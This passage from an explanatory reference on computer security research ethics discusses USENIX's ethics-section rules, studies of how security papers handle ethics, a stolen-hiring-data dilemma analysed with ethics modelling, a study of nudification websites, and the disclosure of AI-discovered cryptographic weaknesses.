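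This system has two gaps. A reviewer who looks only at the technical work may not flag a harmful experiment, and the ethics committee sees a study only after the researchers have finished it. Two senior interviewees recalled an earlier service that advised authors in advance, but it closed because few people used it.

### USENIX's rules for authors

For its 2025 symposium, USENIX required papers to discuss ethics and gave authors an extra page for this discussion and a statement on sharing their research materials. Its guidelines recommend the 2023 trolley problem paper as an accessible introduction to consequentialist and deontological ethics. The guidelines distinguish tangible harms from violations of rights that cause no direct harm. If the two kinds of analysis lead to different conclusions, authors should explain their choice. USENIX also repeats the paper's warning against deciding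 first and finding a justification afterwards.

Hantke and colleagues credit the guidelines to Lujo Bauer and Giancarlo Pellegrino, the program co-chairs that year. Kohno chaired the research ethics committee in 2025, but the strongest evidence that he influenced the guidelines is that they cite the paper.

The guidelines make Scenario C less likely. USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they find it unless they have "strong and convincing reasons" for waiting, and those reasons must concern the interests of users or people in general. The authors in Scenario C give no reasons, so they would risk rejection. But a rejection does not protect the users, because the company still does not know about the flaw. The 2026 rules do not help the employee either, because USENIX requires reviewers to keep submissions confidential, with one stated exception, for checking whether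 authors have sent the same paper to two conferences. USENIX does let authors report flaws to companies during review, so authors cannot use the anonymity rules as an excuse for delay.

USENIX recommends that researchers in the position of Scenario F take ownership of past harm, document what happened, and discuss any steps they have taken to repair the damage or prevent a repeat. This advice favours the honest resubmission, though USENIX warns that following it doesn't guarantee acceptance.

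USENIX also calls it unethical to identify a possible negative outcome, go ahead anyway, and then document how others might avoid it. This rule covers E6 and E7 equally because it depends on what the researchers knew beforehand, not on whether anything crashed. Read literally, though, it could also cover E5 and much ordinary research, since most experiments carry some known risk. The rule makes more sense if it applies only to researchers who apologize later instead of reducing the risk.

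In 2026, USENIX began requiring a stakeholder-based ethics analysis, or a justified alternative, in an appendix of up to one page. Authors must also attest that they believe their research was ethical and that their next steps will be ethical too. The chairs can reject a paper without review if the ethics statement is missing or inadequate, or if the appendix has the wrong name.

The policy, which Li (2026) reproduces in the University of Edinburgh lecture *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*, requires authors to consider everyone the work may affect, including companies, society at large and the research team. They must consider the effects of both the research and its publication. The requirement resembles the first step of ethics modelling, the procedure that Kohno and colleagues proposed in 2023. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) responds to the new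 requirement and suggests that many researchers fall short because they are unaware of their work's ethical implications.

A stakeholder analysis might have helped the researchers in E1, because it would have required them to ask who owned the machines they were scanning. It would probably not have helped those in E4, who sought outside advice but had no way to know about the pumps.

These conference rules matter more now that the US Department of Homeland Security has marked the Menlo Report as archived. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that nothing has replaced it. The paper template for ACM CCS 2026, another leading conference, refers authors to the USENIX policy for detailed guidance.

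### What security papers say about ethics

Kohno and Acar co-authored the 2025 study by Sri Ramulu and colleagues, which shows what researchers wrote about ethics before USENIX made ethics sections mandatory. The team read all 1,154 papers published in 2024 at the field's four leading conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE symposium, ACM CCS and NDSS. Two or three people coded each of the first 460 papers, one person coded each of the rest, and the lead author checked a random 10% of them all.

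They found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers, or 73%. Only 159 discussed weighing risks and benefits or mitigating risks, and 36 mentioned the Menlo Report by name, although 251 contained reasoning that matched at least one of its principles.

Most of the 839 papers offered theory, proofs, system designs or methods for finding flaws, and did not report specific vulnerabilities or studies of people, so they should not all be counted as ethical failures. Of the 116 papers that did involve human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with only about a fifth of the remaining papers. But the Linux researchers also believed they were not studying people, so an author's judgement that ethics doesn't apply is not always reliable. The study could not include research that conferences had rejected or that researchers had decided not to do.

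The team also interviewed 24 security researchers, including reviewers and members of ethics committees. Most found ethics hard to define and often described it in terms of consequences, such as balancing possible harm against possible benefit. One said it might be unethical not to do a little harm if a lot of good would come of it.

This complicates the 2023 paper's argument that reviewers disagree because they use different frameworks. If most researchers already think about consequences, many of their disputes may be about how likely or serious a harm is. But the study also found little consistency in the values and frameworks people used. It cannot show how common each view is, because it had only 24 participants, all volunteers whom the team recruited through its own professional network.

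### Criticism of the new rules

Hantke and colleagues studied the conferences' procedures. They analysed 99 calls for papers dating back to 1998, 12 messages from USENIX program chairs and 37 review forms, and interviewed 10 senior and 10 junior researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. They also searched papers from 2000 to 2024 for words related to ethics. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its call for papers in 2013, in a single sentence. None of the four conferences mentioned the Menlo Report until 2022, ten years after its publication.

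More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. But a program chair said of the requirement to include one that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because it led to rejections without review. Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle of 2025, mostly over missing ethics sections. Over the whole year, it rejected 350 of 2,385 papers for breaking submission rules of any kind, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. Authors evidently learned to comply, but the drop does not show that they thought harder about ethics. Two junior interviewees said they had copied text from other papers or used language models to write the section.

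Six interviewees thought some work, such as cryptography, did not need a long discussion of ethics. Half complained that the same conference changed its guidelines every year. Hantke and colleagues still recommend mandatory ethics sections, but with clear exceptions and a short checklist to help authors see whether one applies. They also want shared rules across conferences, random checks of papers that nobody has flagged, and more outside experts on ethics committees. Two interviewees said that USENIX paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025, and the approach reportedly worked well. These opinions come from a small group that probably cares about ethics more than most, and the study did not measure whether any rule had reduced harm.

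The interviewees saw a lack of ethics education as a major obstacle, and several asked for real example studies rather than abstract scenarios. This challenges the use of the security trolley problems as teaching material, though a class could use both. In spring 2026, Kohno introduced a course on computer security ethics at Georgetown, which he believes is the first university course devoted to the subject.

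In 2023, Kohno and colleagues were collecting cross-cultural data on responses to their dilemmas, but they do not appear to have published it. The 2025 interviews are not a substitute, because the team asked researchers about their own work and reviewing rather than about the scenarios. The participants also came from only six countries: the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Austria and Japan.

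## Stolen data and AI research

In Scenario B, thieves have published people's private data, and the victims have already objected and want everyone to delete it. The hospital patients in the E series, by contrast, could not object to the scans because nobody told them.

### Scenario B: a stolen hiring system

Company B matches job applicants with employers. Applicants send a résumé and answer questions for each job, and the company's AI system forwards only the applicants it ranks highest. Many people suspect the system of racial and gender bias, and some think applicants could manipulate it, but nobody has proof. Thieves break into the company and post everything online, including every application, every past match and the AI model itself. A research group downloads a copy at once. Many applicants then publicly ask for the data to be permanently deleted, and all the public copies disappear.

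The researchers must decide whether to study their copy. They could find out whether the system is biased, count the people it wrongly kept from employers, and propose fixes. They would publish nothing that identifies an applicant, but they would have to keep the data afterwards in case Company B challenged their results. Some of the data is sensitive. An applicant may not have told her current employer that she is looking for another job, and some of the questions are about personal weaknesses.

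Security researchers often study stolen password databases, and Kohno and colleagues take this as a sign that the field at least partly accepts such work. They wanted data more sensitive than passwords for this scenario. They considered data about victims of intimate partner violence and about activists during a revolution, but both would have needed too much explanation.

### The case for studying the data

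On the objective list view of well-being, it is good for people to be able to find jobs they are qualified for, and the research could remove an obstacle to this. The thieves have already exposed the data, so the harm to past applicants has already happened. Analysts expect Company B to process a hundred times as many applicants per month in five years, so future applicants would greatly outnumber past ones. Kohno and colleagues grant that the study could make past applicants unhappy and go against their wishes, but they think it comes out ahead on those measures too, because many more people would benefit.

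The forecast of a hundredfold increase in applicants is less decisive than it looks, because the research mainly benefits those whom the bias would have blocked. Suppose, using this reference's own figures, that Company B has handled 10,000 applicants a month for five years, so the stolen data covers 600,000 people. Five years from now, the company will handle 12 million a year. If the bias blocks 1% of them, and the research has a 10% chance of getting the company to fix it, the research helps an expected 12,000 people a year. That is one person for every 50 in the stolen data, or one for every five after ten years. The study's benefits probably still outweigh its harms, since a fair chance at a job matters far more to most people than an anonymous analysis of an old application. But the argument now depends on that difference in importance, and on the company acting on the results.

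The data could also cause further harm, because someone could steal the researchers' copy after the public copies are gone. Other people probably still have the data, since adversaries in the scenario will study it too, but a second leak could expose it again to the applicants' employers.

### Whether fixing the bias costs anyone a job

Company B shows each employer a limited number of applicants, so a fairer system would add some people to the list and remove others. Kohno and colleagues assume that everyone removed still finds a job they want. They say they do this to simplify the analysis.

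A small model shows how much the assumption matters. Treat a place on the list as a job. Let *e* be the probability that an applicant blocked by the bias finds an equally good job elsewhere, and let *d* be the same probability for the applicant who would lose the place if the company fixed the bias. With the bias, the two of them have 1 + *e* jobs in expectation. Without it they have 1 + *d*. Each correction therefore adds

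*d* − *e* jobs.

The paper sets *d* to 1. If *e* is 0.5, each correction adds half a job. If *d* is really 0.8, the gain falls to 0.3 of a job, and if *d* equals *e*, there is no gain.

So the assumption exaggerates the benefit, but there can still be a case for study if the blocked applicants have worse prospects elsewhere than the people they would replace. That seems likely if other employers share the bias. When jobs are scarce, though, a displaced applicant who finds another job may be taking it from someone else, and the total gain shrinks towards zero. The remaining benefits would be better matches between people and jobs, and that the same groups would no longer lose out repeatedly.

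A deontologist can support fixing the system without the assumption, because nobody has a right to a place they got through racial or gender bias.

### The Kantian case against it

Kohno and colleagues argue that people's rights to privacy and agency cover data they meant to keep private, even after a thief publishes it. Even if publication ended the right to privacy, the applicants explicitly asked for their data to be deleted, and the researchers would be ignoring those requests during and after the study. The research might protect future applicants' right to fair treatment, but the researchers would be using past applicants' data, against their wishes, solely as a means to that end.

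The scenario doesn't let the researchers ask the victims for consent, and Kohno and colleagues think asking wouldn't solve the problem anyway. To contact the victims, the researchers would have to look up their names or addresses in the stolen data, which already violates their privacy. Contacting them could also have unknown consequences. For example, an email to a work address could reveal a victim's job search to their employer.

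Although this rules out looking people up, the researchers could announce the study publicly, ask former applicants to volunteer, and analyse only the volunteers' records. Volunteers might not be typical, so the estimate of bias would be less reliable. A strict Kantian could also object that the researchers were still holding everyone else's records while they waited for replies.

A better compromise is to delete the applications and keep the model. The researchers could then measure the model's bias by testing it on invented résumés that differ only in details that suggest race or gender. This would not use anyone's application, unless the model has memorised parts of its training data. They could not count the people the model had excluded in the past, and Company B could still object to the use of its stolen software. But the Kantian argument in the paper concerns the applicants' rights,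 not the company's. This compromise is easy to miss because each of the scenario's two options covers both the model and the applications.

Kohno and colleagues expect researchers to consult others, starting with their IRB if they work in the United States. They also suggest asking representatives of the breach victims and of the people the bias could harm, or even letting those groups lead the decision.

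### Ethics modelling

Researchers are more likely to notice such compromises if they write down who has what at stake. Kohno and colleagues designed ethics modelling for this purpose. It borrows from threat modelling, in which security engineers list what attackers could damage and how. It has four steps:

1. List all the stakeholders, meaning everyone the decision might affect.
2. For each stakeholder, list the assets that the decision might affect, such as privacy or income.
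3. For each option, stakeholder and asset, write down the benefits and harms, and the rights that the option supports or violates.
4. Consider both a situation in which adversaries appear and one in which they don't.

This table is this reference's own application of the procedure to one option in Scenario B, studying all the data.

| Stakeholder | Asset | Benefits and harms | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
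| Past applicants | Private applications | Distress, and exposure if the researchers' copy leaks | Violates privacy and agency |
| Future applicants | Fair chance at a job | More opportunities for people the bias would block | Supports fair treatment |
| Applicants the bias favours | Place on the employer's list | Some lose their place and must look elsewhere | Violates none |
| Employers | Quality of candidates | Better matches and less manipulation | Violates none |
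| Company B | Reputation and trade secrets | Bad publicity, but a chance to fix the product | May violate property rights |
| Researchers | Careers | A publication, and perhaps a lawsuit | Violates none |

The presence of adversaries changes several of these entries. People who want to cheat the system already have the stolen model, so employers benefit more if the researchers find the weaknesses and suggest defences. But less skilled applicants could also learn to cheat from the published paper, and thieves might target the researchers' copy. With six stakeholders, two options and two situations, a full analysis has at least 24 entries.

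Somebody still has to decide whether the privacy of past applicants outweighs the prospects of future ones, so the table is more useful for improving the plan than for reaching a verdict. If the researchers delete the applications but keep the model, they remove most of the harm in the first row and preserve much of the benefit in the second. The last row shows a possible conflict of interest, because a team that wants a publication has a motive to conclude that the study is acceptable. Kohno and colleagues recommend that decision-makers state what they stand to gain.

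### A study of nudification websites

AI has made it easier to run experiments on people who never agreed to them. In 2025, for example, University of Zurich researchers drew criticism for posting AI-written comments on a Reddit debate forum, without users' consent, to test how persuasive the comments were.

Other AI research examines products whose purpose is to violate consent. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025), which Kohno co-authored, examined 20 websites that use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude image. Nineteen of them specialised in images of women, and only half mentioned that users need the consent of the person in the photo. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a later study of such fake nudes on the forum 4chan, describes the 2025 study as the first systematic audit of commercial nudification services.

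The team did not upload any photos, including stock photos and pictures of celebrities or themselves, because they thought it would be unethical to give images of real people to potentially hostile website operators. As a result, they could report what the websites advertised but not whether the features worked. They argue that the advertised features are still worth knowing, because these show what users expect and what future versions will probably provide.

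They also withheld the websites' names to avoid sending them visitors or raising their search rankings, and illustrated the paper with artists' sketches. They recognised that bad actors could learn from the paper, but expected it to help people trying to reduce the harm.

Some of the precautions protected the researchers and the people around them. The team hired a therapist for its members and kept other people on campus from seeing the websites. It also hired an expert to check the paper for insensitive language.

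The hardest choice resembles the one in Scenario B. The team's screenshots may show people who never agreed to appear on these websites, but other researchers need the evidence to check the findings. Gibson and colleagues keep the data in a protected collection and review each request for access. They plan to verify who is asking and why, and they may forbid recipients to share the data, publish the images or name the websites.

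A strict Kantian could object to keeping the screenshots at all, since the people in them did not consent to that either. The objection is weaker than in Scenario B because the study analyses the websites rather than the people in the pictures. But a leak could still harm those people. Blurring them in the stored screenshots would reduce the risk but make it harder for later researchers to check what the websites displayed.

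### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

AI companies also have to decide what to disclose when their own models find flaws. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

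According to the companies, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. They also do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies want everyone to switch to it sooner.

The following comparison with the security trolley problems is this reference's own. In the Company D series, one company can protect all users with a patch. Here, the people who must act include software makers, banks and governments around the world. Nobody could warn them all in secret, just as the researchers in Scenario A could not tell every doctor without the news getting out.

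Telling one government first is a reasonable way to coordinate a response, but that government has its own interests. The US National Security Agency (NSA) helps protect American systems and also gathers foreign intelligence, so it could use an unpublished weakness to read other countries' messages. People outside the United States have just as much at stake, so early notice raises a question of fairness, as in Scenario C.

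Others soon heard at least part of the news. On December 2, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the early reactions. British officials confirmed that the discovery affected cryptography in use, and eight technology companies, including Apple and Google, urged organisations to switch as soon as possible.

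These warnings left out which standards were affected and how badly. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes the speculation that resulted, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Some of this alarm came from how little people had been told, whereas the patients in Scenario A are frightened because the researchers tell them about a flaw.

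Naming the algorithms would have reassured people who don't rely on them and shown organisations which systems to move first. It would also have shown attackers where to look. Publication is much safer when nobody uses the affected system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

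### A slow remedy

Company D needs six months to issue a patch, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. The newsletter writer Parekh notes in *AI* (2026) that the US standards agency published the first post-quantum standards in 2024 and that governments have set deadlines running to 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

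Even a fast migration would leave some people exposed, because new cryptography cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. In the advisory that Tsai quotes, the NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt it later.

This strengthens the argument that users have a right to know. The flaw in Scenario A doesn't increase a patient's risk, but here, people who knew that someone might read today's messages in a few years could choose not to send them. A general warning only partly respects that right, because users still can't tell which of their services are affected.

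### Independent discovery

In D2, the researchers expect attackers to find the flaw within a year. Here, nobody knows when someone else will find the weaknesses. Two companies found them separately, which suggests that others could too, but this is weaker evidence about attackers without models as capable as the companies'.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Shafi Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to assess a discovery and respond to it. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. Cryptography became strong through decades of open research and attempts to break it, and she thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. If legitimate researchers slow down, their adversaries can still make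 the same discoveries independently.

Her distinction is sound, but slower research could still delay a dangerous discovery, even without preventing it, and a delay is valuable while the world is replacing its cryptography. But researchers who stop looking can't warn anyone. The secrecy she accepts also has a drawback by her own standards, because outside cryptographers can't review methods that the companies withhold. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her article in their statement, also have an interest in continuing the research.

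A public warning can speed up the migration, but it also tells attackers that there is something to find. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attacker discovering the weaknesses is 2% each month. If the migration takes *M* months, the probability of a discovery before it ends is

1 − 0.98^*M*.

The overall probability is about 70% for a five-year migration. If a warning doubled the monthly chance to 4%, it would also have to cut the migration to just under 30 months, about half the time, to keep that probability the same. The warning could do more good than this probability reflects if organisations moved their most important systems first. The companies have not published enough for outsiders to estimate how much their warning helped attackers.
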